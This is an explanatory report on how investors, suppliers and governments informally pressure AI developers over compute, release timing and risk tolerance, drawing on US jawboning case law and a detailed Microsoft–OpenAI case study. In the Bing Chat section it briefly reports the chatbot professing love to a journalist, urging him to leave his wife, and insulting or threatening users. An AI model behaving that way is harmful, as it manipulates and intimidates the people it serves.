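# Informal pressure from investors and regulators on AI developers' scaling and release decisions

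## What informal pressure is and how it differs from formal rules

Informal pressure is an attempt to change a decision by request, condition, threat or promise, without a rule or order that legally compels the change. A formal rule is a law, regulation, licence condition or official order that binds those it applies to, and that an authority can enforce and they can challenge. For example, a regulator that orders a company to postpone a product must point to a law that permits the order, and the company can contest the order in court. If an official instead phones the company and asks for the same postponement, the official needs no such law, and the company can decline without breaking the law.

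Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, face both formal rules and informal pressure. The informal pressure comes from private parties as well as governments. An investor can attach a condition to its money, and a chip supplier can hint that it will serve friendlier customers first. Informal pressure from governments has an older name, jawboning. *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* (Lakier, 2026) uses the word for officials' efforts to press others, usually private companies, into doing what the officials cannot or would rather not compel. In one of its examples, from the early 1960s, President John F. Kennedy threatened US steel companies with antitrust investigations and the loss of Pentagon contracts to get them to keep to an earlier agreement not to raise prices.

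### Three decisions that pressure can change

Compute is the chips and machine time that developers use to train and run their models. Developers seldom have as much as their teams want, so they have to divide it among pretraining, serving customers, experiments and safety research. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of data. A developer may have to decide years in advance how much compute to buy, and its lenders and chip suppliers have an interest in that decision.

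The second decision is when to release a model. A frontier model is a model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Once it is trained, its developer can release it publicly right away, keep it in-house, or use a staged release, which gives the model to selected users first and to the public later. A few weeks matter commercially because rivals release models too. They also matter for safety because part of the testing happens between the end of training and the launch, so an earlier launch usually leaves less time for it.

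Informal pressure can also affect how much risk a developer accepts. No test can prove a new model harmless, so the developer has to decide how much remaining danger is tolerable, which safeguards are good enough and which uses to refuse. Pressure on this decision is probably the hardest to see from outside, because a developer can lower its standard without changing its budget or launch date. This could lead to unsafe scaling, which means training or deploying a more capable model before anyone has assessed its risks and put adequate safeguards in place.

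Pressure can push any of these decisions either way. An investor may want a launch sooner while a minister wants it later, or the reverse, and the term "informal pressure" does not imply that either is right or wrong.

### Who holds a lever

A request carries weight when the person making it can give or withhold something the recipient wants. Five groups have this kind of power over AI developers.

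| Holder | What the holder can give | What the holder can withhold or impose |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | New money, patience with losses | The next instalment, votes for directors, a public sale of shares |
| Compute suppliers | Early access to chips, spare data-centre capacity, credit | A place in the queue, or any leniency on a take-or-pay commitment (a contract under which the buyer pays for capacity whether or not it uses it) |
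| Large customers | A big contract, a public endorsement | Renewal of the contract |
| Regulators | Approval, an assurance that a launch will meet no objection, leniency | An investigation, a slow review, formal enforcement |
| Heads of government | Public contracts, export permission, diplomatic support | All of these, and public blame |

One party may have several kinds of influence over a developer. A cloud company that owns a stake in a developer can speak as both investor and supplier in the same conversation. A government is a customer as well as a regulator, as Anthropic found in its dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models.

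Heads of government differ from other sources of informal pressure because they can influence how other people use their powers. In a 2024 dissent, reproduced by FindLaw (2024), Justice Samuel Alito listed the ways Facebook is exposed to this kind of pressure. Facebook depends on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields it from civil liability for what its users post. It is vulnerable to antitrust suits, one of which its chief executive had described as an "existential" threat. It also relies on American diplomacy when foreign regulators threaten its business abroad. The officials in that case wanted Facebook to act against posts about vaccines, which have no connection to antitrust law or foreign relations, so the power behind a request can be unrelated to the request itself.

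The government bodies that test AI models have little formal power. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test by agreement with developers, so a developer can in principle refuse. Their findings can influence developers because a minister, a regulator or a customer might act on them.

### How a request compares with a rule

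In the late 1950s, Rhode Island began using informal pressure alongside its formal criminal law on obscenity, as described in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). The criminal law could punish a bookseller only after a trial. The informal pressure came from a Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth, which reviewed books and magazines and wrote to wholesale distributors on official stationery, naming titles its members found objectionable for readers under 18. The letters asked for cooperation or gave thanks for it in advance, and usually mentioned the commission's duty to recommend prosecutions. Max Silverstein & Sons, a wholesaler that supplied most of the state with the paperbacks of four New York publishers, received at least 35 of these notices. It refused new orders for the listed titles and sent staff to collect unsold copies from shops. A police officer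 usually visited soon after a notice arrived to ask what the company had done.

The two systems had very different legal bases. The commission had no power to ban a book or fine a seller. An official can make a request with only the authority to speak, but a command requires a statute that covers it.

The commission's notices were also less public than laws, which legislatures publish. It sent them to distributors and, so far as the record showed, never to the publishers whose books it was stopping. Lakier notes that officials can generally hide informal action from public scrutiny far more easily than formal action, which is why nobody can say with much confidence how common it is.

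Informal pressure also treats firms less equally than formal rules do. A rule binds every firm in its class, while a request reaches only the firms that an official happens to know or those with the most to lose, and rivals who were not asked benefit from the others' restraint. This may be the most serious defect of informal pressure among AI developers, who watch one another's launch dates closely.

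Informal pressure works much faster than formal rules. In 1952 a New York police captain complained to a House committee that when he seized a bookseller's stock, the criminal court took months to finish the case. By contrast, Lakier reports that in 1971 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, published a notice that cast doubt on the licences of stations that played songs glorifying drugs. A few weeks later its staff sent out a list of 22 songs. Stations across the country dropped the songs as soon as they received the list, and the FCC didn't have to do anything more.

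In *Bantam Books*, Rhode Island allowed no hearing before a title went on the list and no judicial review afterwards. Justice John Harlan, the only dissenter, thought this mattered less than the majority did. He argued that the lists did not enforce themselves, and that a substantial business with competent lawyers could ask a court for a declaration, or keep selling and defend itself if a prosecutor brought charges. But the majority of the U.S. Supreme Court observed in a footnote that a distributor who gives up a few titles is unlikely to lose enough money to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

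An official can withdraw an informal request with another telephone call, while repealing a rule requires a formal procedure. A company can go back on its word just as easily. The steel companies lowered their prices under pressure from Kennedy, but less than a year later all of them had raised prices again.

Formal rules therefore work better where a society wants predictability, equal burdens and a result that outlasts the officials who obtained it. They also bind companies that would refuse an informal request. Lakier, a critic of jawboning, still lists several merits of informal pressure. Election officials and national security experts know things that a company does not, and their warnings can lead it to a better decision. A police warning about legal risk can deter an offence without the expense and distress of a prosecution. Public criticism can hold powerful private companies accountable.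 One could add that an official can raise a concern about a specific AI model the week it appears, as US officials did when they asked OpenAI to limit releases in 2026, whereas a legislature has to define a class of models in advance.

### When a developer yields

A developer that looks only to its own costs and benefits will comply with a request when

*c* < *pL* + *b*

where *c* is the cost of complying, *p* is the chance that the other side retaliates against a refusal, *L* is the loss that retaliation would cause, and *b* is the value of the favours that the developer would lose by refusing.

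In a hypothetical case, an official asks a developer to hold back a model for six weeks, which would cost it $40 million in sales. The developer estimates that refusing would carry a 5 per cent chance of an investigation by the official's agency, and that an investigation would cost it $500 million in legal fees, lost customers and wasted time. The official has also been helping the developer get a power connection for a data centre. That help is worth $20 million and would end if the developer refused. The expected cost of refusing, *pL* + *b*, is therefore $25 million + $20 million = $45 million. This is more than the $40 million cost of waiting, so the developer waits.

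The result is sensitive to the developer's guess about *p*. At 3 per cent, the total falls to $35 million and the developer launches on time. The tipping point is *p* = (*c* − *b*)/*L*, which is 4 per cent here. Without the power connection, it would be 8 per cent.

This calculation doesn't depend on whether the agency has a good legal case. The $500 million is the cost of going through an investigation, and the developer would pay much of it even if the agency found nothing. So the developer may agree to a request with no legal force because waiting is cheaper, even if it is sure that nobody can order it to wait and thinks retaliation is unlikely.

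The contrast between radio stations and steel companies fits the condition well, and Lakier explains it in almost the same terms. A station earned its money from advertising and had thousands of songs to play, so dropping 22 cost it almost nothing, while losing its licence would ruin it. The FCC's chairman had also made the threat credible by telling a congressional hearing that he would probably vote to take the licence from a station that played a song the whole commission thought promoted drugs. Steel companies sold a few products at competitive prices, so lower prices reduced all their earnings. Social media companies during the Covid-19 pandemic fell between the two. They often turned down officials' requests, and Lakier suggests their size and power may be the reason.

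By the same reasoning, an AI developer would probably agree fairly readily to a short delay to one product but fight hard over a training run that its next several products depend on. A developer with several sources of money and compute would probably also be harder to sway than one with a single backer. But these predictions come from a simple model that leaves things out, such as the effect of complying on later requests. Lakier thinks that successful pressure campaigns encourage further ones. If so, a developer deciding whether to comply also has to consider the requests that would follow.

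Pressure in the opposite direction adds to *c*, the cost of complying. Suppose an investor in the invented case would object to the six-week delay, and the developer sees a 10 per cent chance of losing $200 million of new investment over it. The cost of complying rises from $40 million to $60 million, so the developer refuses the official and launches.

If the developer already wanted to wait, perhaps because its own tests had gone badly, *c* is zero or less. It will do what the official asked, but it would have done so without the request. Pressure explains a decision only when *c* is positive and *pL* + *b* exceeds it.

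### Where US law draws the line

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from abridging freedom of speech, and American courts have used it to separate lawful requests from unlawful threats. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) describes this as distinguishing attempts to "convince" from attempts to "coerce". The distinction rests mainly on three Supreme Court decisions, none of which concerned AI.

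In *Bantam Books*, the state argued that its commission only exhorted booksellers and advised them of their rights. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the wholesaler was "free" to ignore the notices, because refusing would have broken no law. But it held that his compliance "was not voluntary", because people do not lightly disregard a public officer's thinly veiled threat to start criminal proceedings. The wholesaler had testified that he pulled the books to avoid possible court action. The Court struck down the commission's practice as a system of informal censorship, but still allowed officers to consult a business privately if their real aim is to help it obey a valid law.

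A later U.S. Supreme Court case, *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), involved a subtler threat. The NRA, a gun-rights organisation, sued Maria Vullo, the former head of the New York agency that supervises insurers and banks. The case had not reached trial, so the Court took the NRA's allegations as true. According to those allegations, Vullo met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's of London in February 2018, about two weeks after a school shooting in Florida. She brought up technical infractions in their line of business and said her agency would be less interested in pursuing them if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. She also promised to ignore the underwriters of similar policies that other organisations, including the state bar association, offered their members, and Lloyd's accepted the deal.

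All nine justices held that these allegations, if true, described a violation. A plaintiff has to allege conduct that someone could reasonably understand, in context, as a threat of adverse government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Lower courts had been weighing four factors, and the Court approved them as a guide:

- the official's choice of words and tone;
- whether the official has regulatory authority;
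- whether the recipient perceived a threat;
- whether the official referred to adverse consequences.

No single factor is decisive. Authority matters because people take a strongly worded letter from a federal prosecutor more seriously than the same letter from a school board in another state. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately to warn lower courts against treating the factors as a checklist, which he thought had misled the appeals court.

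In its opinion, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to distinguish threats from inducements. An offer to overlook an offence can coerce as surely as a threat to prosecute it, so *b* counts as well as *L* in the compliance condition. Everyone agreed that the NRA's insurance programmes broke New York law, and Vullo was entitled to pursue those violations, but not to use them to silence the NRA.

The reach of *Vullo* is disputed. Lakier reads it as categorically barring officials from using threats or promises to get speech suppressed, however mild the threat and whether or not it works. Several lower courts had previously required pressure strong enough to overwhelm the recipient. She concedes that some judges may miss the change, since the opinion stays close to its facts and does not expressly reject the earlier rulings. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in her concurrence that coercion alone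 does not violate the First Amendment, because enforcing any law involves some coercion, and that a plaintiff must also show an injury to speech. This requirement could be a serious obstacle for an AI developer, because a request to postpone a training run or buy chips from someone else might be plainly coercive and still fall outside the doctrine if a court saw no expression at stake.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), four weeks after *Vullo*, made such claims harder to bring. Two states and five social media users had sued dozens of federal officials for pressing platforms to suppress posts about Covid-19 and elections. Six of the nine justices ruled against them without deciding whether the officials had coerced anyone. The majority held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, which requires people who sue to show an injury that the defendant caused and that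 a court order would remedy. They needed evidence that a specific official had pressed a specific platform about a specific topic before that platform suppressed a specific plaintiff's speech on it. Because they wanted an order against future conduct, they also had to show that the same thing was likely to happen again.

They could not do it, largely because the platforms had their own reasons for restricting misinformation. Facebook had announced stricter rules on Covid-19 misinformation in early February 2021, before White House officials began writing to it. The platforms also kept enforcing such rules after the government had scaled back its pandemic response, so an order against the officials would probably have changed little.

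Alito, writing for the three dissenters, read the same correspondence differently. A White House adviser had told Facebook that his colleagues were "considering our options on what to do about it". Officials spoke publicly of antitrust enforcement and changes to section 230. Facebook asked how it could "get back to a good place" with the White House, and tightened its policies soon afterwards. Alito warned that officials who read *Murthy* together with *Vullo* would conclude that a sophisticated enough coercive campaign may succeed.

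The plaintiffs in the three cases were the publishers, the NRA, and the states and users. The companies under pressure, which were the wholesaler, the insurers and the platforms, did not join the suits. An AI developer that sued would have an easier time establishing standing, since it would be both the target of the pressure and the party harmed by it, but it would also be suing people whose goodwill it needs.

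The First Amendment binds only governments, so this doctrine does not restrain an investor, a chip supplier or a private customer. They are limited by contract, company law and competition law. An investor can refuse an instalment if the developer has missed a condition in their contract, but cannot withhold money it already owes. Company directors owe their duties to the company and need not do what one shareholder wants. Directors of a public benefit corporation, who must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns, have an additional ground for refusing. Competition law may prohibit a dominant supplier from using scarce capacity to shut out rivals. An investor who says that further funding depends on a faster launch will usually not breach any of these limits.

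### How to tell whether pressure worked

A developer that yields to informal pressure rarely says so, because admitting it would show other officials and investors that asking works and would embarrass whoever asked. The effect of pressure can also be overstated. A company may blame a regulator for a late product, and an official may claim credit for restraint that the company had already planned.

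Much of what outsiders know about the American cases comes from lawsuits. The *Vullo* papers include minutes in which the Lloyd's board discussed the agency's investigation, and an allegation that the chairman of Lockton, an insurance broker, telephoned the NRA in distress to say that his firm would drop it rather than risk its New York licence. The White House emails in *Murthy* also became public through litigation. Without a lawsuit, the evidence is mostly company statements, regulatory filings and press reports citing unnamed sources, and it deserves less confidence.

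For each case of suspected pressure on an AI developer there are four questions to answer:

1. What did someone ask the developer to do?
2. What lever stood behind the request?
3. What did the developer change?
4. What else could explain the change?

The radio stations of 1971 are a clear case of informal pressure. The FCC wanted certain songs off the air and controlled the stations' licences, and the stations dropped the songs as soon as they had the list. It is hard to think of another reason why stations all over the country would drop the same 22 songs at once.

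Jill Hines, a health activist who had the strongest evidence among the *Murthy* plaintiffs, is a harder case. In 2021 a White House official passed on a suggestion that Facebook stop recommending groups with a history of vaccine misinformation, and three months later Facebook deleted one of her groups. The government also had leverage over Facebook. But according to the opinion on FindLaw, Facebook had replied within about a week that it no longer recommended any health groups, the suggestion concerned recommendations rather than deletion, and Facebook had begun restricting her pages in October 2020, under the previous administration. The answer to the fourth question therefore leaves little reason to infer that the request caused the deletion.

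Sometimes the second question is enough. When the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency forwarded reports of election misinformation to platforms, it typically added that it would take no action, favourable or unfavourable, whatever they decided. A sceptical platform might have doubted that, but on its face the agency had given up its leverage.

A change made before a request cannot be a response to it, but a company may guess what an official wants and act before anyone asks. For example, some radio stations went well beyond the FCC's list and stopped playing certain artists altogether. Such anticipation leaves almost no evidence, so the four questions will usually not reveal it. Influence counts as documented if a participant or a document links the request to the change, and as inferred if only the order of events suggests a link.

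## Microsoft and OpenAI: an investor that also supplies the compute

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud supplier, so one company could affect both the laboratory's funding and its ability to train models.

Much of the evidence about Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, a co-founder who left OpenAI in 2018, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2024, accusing them of abandoning the nonprofit's mission. He later added Microsoft as a defendant. A jury rejected the lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents from the case and notes that the exhibits are a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims. The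 emails still show what people wrote at the time, but Microsoft's lawyers would probably have selected different ones.

### What Microsoft's money bought

Before 2019, Microsoft had little influence over OpenAI. In 2016 Altman negotiated what he called a $50 million donation of compute over three years, and OpenAI moved its work from Amazon's cloud to Microsoft's Azure. A year later, OpenAI asked for far more compute to train a system that could beat the best players of the video game Dota 2. Microsoft's cloud executives thought this would be far too expensive and declined, so OpenAI went to Google. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated his company like "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs" (the chips used to train AI models).

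The 2019 agreement made switching much harder. Microsoft invested $1 billion in a new for-profit arm of OpenAI in exchange for exclusive cloud supply and a commercial licence to its technology. Scott had written to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that Google's lead in training models made him "very, very worried". Microsoft added $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz, but paid the money in stages. om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026) cites a regulatory filing in which Microsoft had paid $11.8 billion of a $13 billion commitment by the end of March 2026.

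Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board. But according to an OpenAI memo from June 2019, "Major Decisions" needed the approval of limited partners who had contributed most of the capital, and Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent. This gave it an effective veto over changes to the company's structure, distributions to partners, and any merger or dissolution. GeekWire's list of these decisions does not include training runs or launch dates, so any influence that Microsoft had over those came from its licence or from what OpenAI feared losing.

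Under one clause that favoured OpenAI, Microsoft would lose access to later models if OpenAI's board declared that the company had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI on its own, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had tied the definition to a system's capacity to earn about $100 billion in profits, which would have put a declaration many years off.

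Microsoft had also become dependent on OpenAI. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that the investment was a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, and had to divert scarce compute from its own AI teams. An investor in that position can't easily withdraw, so any threat to do so is less credible.

### A revenue target and a subscription

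The most direct evidence of Microsoft pressing OpenAI concerns revenue. Mira Murati, then a vice-president at OpenAI and later its chief technology officer, wrote in her notes that the goal people at the company cited most often in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott said OpenAI needed to reach that figure to justify the next investment, which might be as much as $10 billion. OpenAI expanded its sales team and its business with large companies.

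The *L* in the compliance condition was very large here. Suppose, using two invented numbers, that missing the target carried a 10 per cent chance of losing the investment, and that the investment was worth $2 billion more to OpenAI than the next-best offer. Then *pL* is $200 million, which is twice the revenue Microsoft was asking for and surely more than the cost of hiring salespeople.

This evidence has a weakness, since Murati was relaying Altman's account of what Nadella and Scott had said. If Altman wanted his researchers to care about sales, he may have found it convenient to blame an investor. He had his own reasons to want revenue. In February 2021 he emailed Microsoft's team that he hoped "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can", and offered to move well away from the agreed outline of terms. He also seemed untroubled by the cost of building AGI. Fortune (2024) quotes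 him telling Stanford students that he did not care whether OpenAI burned $500 million or $50 billion a year. OpenAI needed investors because of its ambition to build AGI, which predates Microsoft's money.

A smaller request followed the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. In mid-January 2023 Nadella texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would start charging for it. Altman hoped to be ready by the end of the month and asked if Nadella had a preference. Nadella answered that sooner was best. Legal issues delayed the subscription slightly, and it launched on 1 February. The request probably changed nothing, because OpenAI had already planned the subscription and had turned away 50 million people for lack of capacity.

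### The test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve releases of OpenAI's most capable models by either company. In June 2024 Kevin Roose reported in the New York Times that Microsoft might have bypassed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told him that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. Some OpenAI staff believed that it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Kokotajlo had heard that the board did not approve the test, that it learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and that it then did nothing to stop a wider release.

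Microsoft gave two different responses. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, first told the newspaper that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models. After the article appeared, he acknowledged that Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. He said the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but had approved them later. The first answer may have been an honest mistake, because Microsoft had been testing chat features based on older models in India since late 2020. The second is the best evidence that the tests took place without prior approval, because the admission went against the company's interest.

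OpenAI's directors seem to have learned of the breach by accident. In *The Optimist*, her 2025 biography of Altman, the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey writes that an employee mentioned it to one of them as the director was leaving a long board meeting. Neither Altman nor Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had raised it in the meeting. Helen Toner, who was a director at the time of the breach, said on the TED AI Show in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors could hardly tell how well those processes worked.

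This case doesn't fit the four questions well. Nobody has described a request from Microsoft to OpenAI before the test; Microsoft already had access to the model and used it. Microsoft's leverage, if it had any, mattered afterwards. OpenAI was negotiating for $10 billion that winter, and a quarrel with its only cloud supplier over a small test would have been damaging. This could explain why nobody at OpenAI pursued the breach further, but the influence is inferred, since no document or witness has made that connection.

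OpenAI's leaders also appear to have been lax about safety reviews in cases that did not involve Microsoft. According to Hagey, Altman told the board that the joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but when Toner asked for proof, she found approval for only one. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports Murati's sworn testimony that Altman wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked if she thought he was telling the truth, she said no.

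### Bing Chat and the race with Google

Microsoft launched a chatbot inside Bing on 7 February 2023, first to a limited group with a waiting list. The chatbot ran on GPT-4, as Microsoft confirmed five weeks later when OpenAI released that model under its own name. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had advised Microsoft to move more slowly, because reducing the model's inaccurate and bizarre answers would take time, and that Microsoft had gone ahead anyway.

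The warnings were justified. In a two-hour conversation that Roose published on 16 February, the chatbot said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Other users posted exchanges in which it insulted or threatened them. On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, because it had found that long conversations confused the model. It relaxed these limits over the following weeks.

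In this episode, Microsoft made the risky release itself, against OpenAI's reported advice. Its licence gave it the contractual right to do so, so it did not have to persuade OpenAI to launch anything. OpenAI knew the model best and could advise delay, but Microsoft chose the date and had the stronger commercial reason to hurry. Google had most of the search market and Bing had a small share, so an embarrassing answer would have harmed Google far more than Bing.

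Nadella wanted Google to react, and on launch day he told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Google had announced its chatbot, Bard, one day earlier. An advertisement for Bard contained a factual error about a space telescope, and on 8 February Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value. Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

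Bing Chat intensified a race that OpenAI had started with ChatGPT. Before Microsoft launched Bing Chat, The New York Times had reported in December 2022 that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, and in January that Google planned to recalibrate how much risk it would accept and to speed up its reviews. OpenAI had released ChatGPT without telling its own directors, two of whom, Toner and Tasha McCauley, found out from screenshots on Twitter. Altman called ChatGPT a research preview of existing technology.

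Google's haste came from rivalry, which can push a developer to accept more risk without anyone making a request. Nobody asked Google for a launch or threatened it, so this wasn't informal pressure in the sense used here. Rivalry and informal pressure are hard to separate in OpenAI's case, because its largest investor was also competing with Google and wanted to use OpenAI's models to do it.

### Altman's dismissal and return

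On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Murati, whom the board had chosen as interim chief executive, warned Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard. Brockman resigned the same day. By Saturday evening Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had papers ready for a new subsidiary that could hire Altman and anyone who followed him. On Sunday night Nadella announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team.

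Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff and matching their pay and the shares they had not yet received would cost about $25 billion. OpenAI had about 770 employees, so the average was more than $30 million each, although the amounts must have varied enormously.

On Monday, employees wrote to the board that they would leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. More than 700 eventually signed the letter. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured them that there were jobs for everyone. The assurance made the threat believable. Without it, employees who resigned might have lost most of their wealth, and the directors could have waited to see how many would actually leave.

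The employees also had money at stake in a planned share sale. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a purchase of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times that of early 2023. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after Altman returned. Someone who signed the letter could therefore have been protecting the share sale, securing a job at Microsoft or supporting a chief executive they admired. Toner said in the same podcast that staff heard only two possibilities, Altman's immediate return or the end of the company, and that some were afraid to go against him.

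The witnesses disagree about what Microsoft asked for. McCauley recalled that Nadella "wanted to restore things to as they had been", while Nadella testified that he never demanded Altman's return, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*. In Republic World's *'Amateur City'*, Nadella denies pressing the board and says he wanted stability and an explanation he never got. Daily Tribune's *Musk-OpenAI clash pulls in Microsoft* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that he also acknowledged helping Altman return. These accounts can all be true, because a company can help an executive return without demanding it, by making the alternative worse for the board.

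According to Courthouse News, he testified that he worried about mass departures and wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from joining Google or Musk, or founding a rival. Hiring them was expensive and was Microsoft's second choice.

The evidence about the new board is much firmer. On 21 November Altman asked Nadella, Scott and Smith what they thought of possible directors. Nadella answered "No" to one name, and Scott gave a "strong strong no" to another. GeekWire reports that a later version of the exhibit identifies the second as Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Smith thought it too risky to let Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, help decide Altman's future, but Altman accepted him anyway. That night OpenAI announced a board of Summers, Bret Taylor and Adam D'Angelo, with Altman back as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist,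 left the board. Microsoft then took a non-voting observer's seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

Microsoft had no contractual right to screen directors. Altman consulted it because he needed its compute and the money it had not yet paid. Microsoft's influence over the board's composition and the staff's demand for Altman's return are both documented, but it is harder to say how much Microsoft's offer to hire the staff contributed to his return. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal, then changed his mind because he feared that the threatened departures would destroy the company. That threat would have been serious even if Google had been hiring instead. Loyalty and the share sale might have been enough to bring Altman back without Microsoft, but its offer made it much easier for staff to leave.

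The crisis did not concern a particular model, and it affected risk indirectly, through its effect on the board. The directors had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive, but they learned that staff and a large partner could reverse the dismissal within five days. Their successors may be more reluctant to use that power.

### What a large partner can contribute to safety

Microsoft's role can also be read more favourably. Safety testing takes compute and staff, and a laboratory with a rich backer can afford both without having to launch products to survive. Microsoft gave OpenAI discounted computing early on, when, by Nadella's account, other investors had turned it down. It also agreed to the joint safety board. A company that sells software to banks, hospitals and governments has a reputation to protect, as Microsoft had learned in 2016, when it withdrew its chatbot Tay within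 a day because users had got it to post racist messages.

Microsoft restricted Bing Chat ten days after launch, which supports this reading. The Indian test is evidence against it, because almost nobody outside the two companies knew about the missing approval until 2024. Reputation seems to work best against failures that customers can see, and they usually can't see a skipped review unless something goes wrong.

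Funding does not automatically reach safety work. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Former staff told reporters in 2024 that the team doing this research never received it. OpenAI itself decided how to divide its compute, and there is no sign that Microsoft asked for this. Microsoft did expect a return on its investment, though. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes planning documents from early 2023 that set the $92 billion target.

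### How the competition authorities saw it

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) spent more than a year deciding whether the partnership counted as a merger. The lowest level of control in UK merger law is "material influence", the ability to affect a company's policy without directing it. In March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft had acquired material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained control of its commercial policy, so there was no merger to investigate. The CMA gave weight to OpenAI's reduced reliance on Microsoft's compute after Microsoft gave up exclusive supply in January 2025 in return for a right of first refusal on new capacity.

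The CMA's decision was about jurisdiction, and the CMA stressed that it had not found the partnership free of competition concerns. Still, the CMA had access to confidential documents and judged that Microsoft could influence OpenAI's policy but not dictate it, which fits the episodes above.

In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had obtained shares of revenue, consultation rights and some control or exclusivity rights, and that developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it costly to change supplier and could give cloud companies sensitive information about a developer's technology and business. That information would also help an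 investor apply pressure, because the investor would know when a developer was short of compute or behind schedule. The report studied competition and did not examine whether partners had hurried a launch or weakened a safety review.

### The restructuring of 2025 and the terms since

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would replace its capped-profit arm, which limited investors' returns, with a public benefit corporation. Microsoft executive Michael Wetter testified that his company's veto over changes to OpenAI's structure covered this conversion. OpenAI also faced a deadline, because money from the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on the conversion being completed by the end of 2025.

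An investor with a veto over one decision can therefore use it to win concessions on others. OpenAI had no duty to buy more cloud services from Microsoft, but it needed Microsoft's consent and could not get it without giving something in return. OpenAI looked for ways to put pressure on Microsoft too. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour and asking federal regulators to review the contract. The two sides also disagreed about OpenAI's value, which Microsoft's bankers put at $122 billion to $177 billion and OpenAI's bankers put at $353 billion.

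Microsoft and OpenAI closed the deal on 28 October 2025. It gave Microsoft a stake of roughly 27 per cent, worth about $135 billion, and committed OpenAI to buying another $250 billion of Azure services (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft lost its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute, but it may now pursue AGI alone or with others. If it uses OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone declares AGI, limits on training compute apply, though they are far above the scale of the leading models of the time. *Ahead of AGI, Microsoft and OpenAI Redefine Their Partnership* (Mohamed, 2025) explains that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns a minority of the shares but keeps control of the company.

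The two companies amended the agreement again in April 2026, and Microsoft (2026) published the main points.

| Term | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud supply | Exclusive to Microsoft, then a right of first refusal from January 2025 | No right of first refusal; OpenAI's programming interface stays exclusive to Azure | OpenAI may use any cloud for all products, which normally ship first on Azure |
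| Microsoft's rights to models | End for later models if OpenAI's board declares AGI | Run through 2032, including models after AGI | Run through 2032 but are no longer exclusive |
| Who decides that AGI exists | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares it and an independent panel verifies | The answer no longer affects revenue sharing |
| OpenAI's payments from revenue | A share to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

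The changes to the AGI clause removed a financial reason OpenAI may have had to reach AGI sooner, or to claim that it had. Under the oldest terms, OpenAI could threaten Microsoft with a declaration of AGI, and under the 2025 terms it could have stopped sharing revenue by convincing a panel that it had reached AGI. Since April 2026, the payments have not depended on what OpenAI's models can do.

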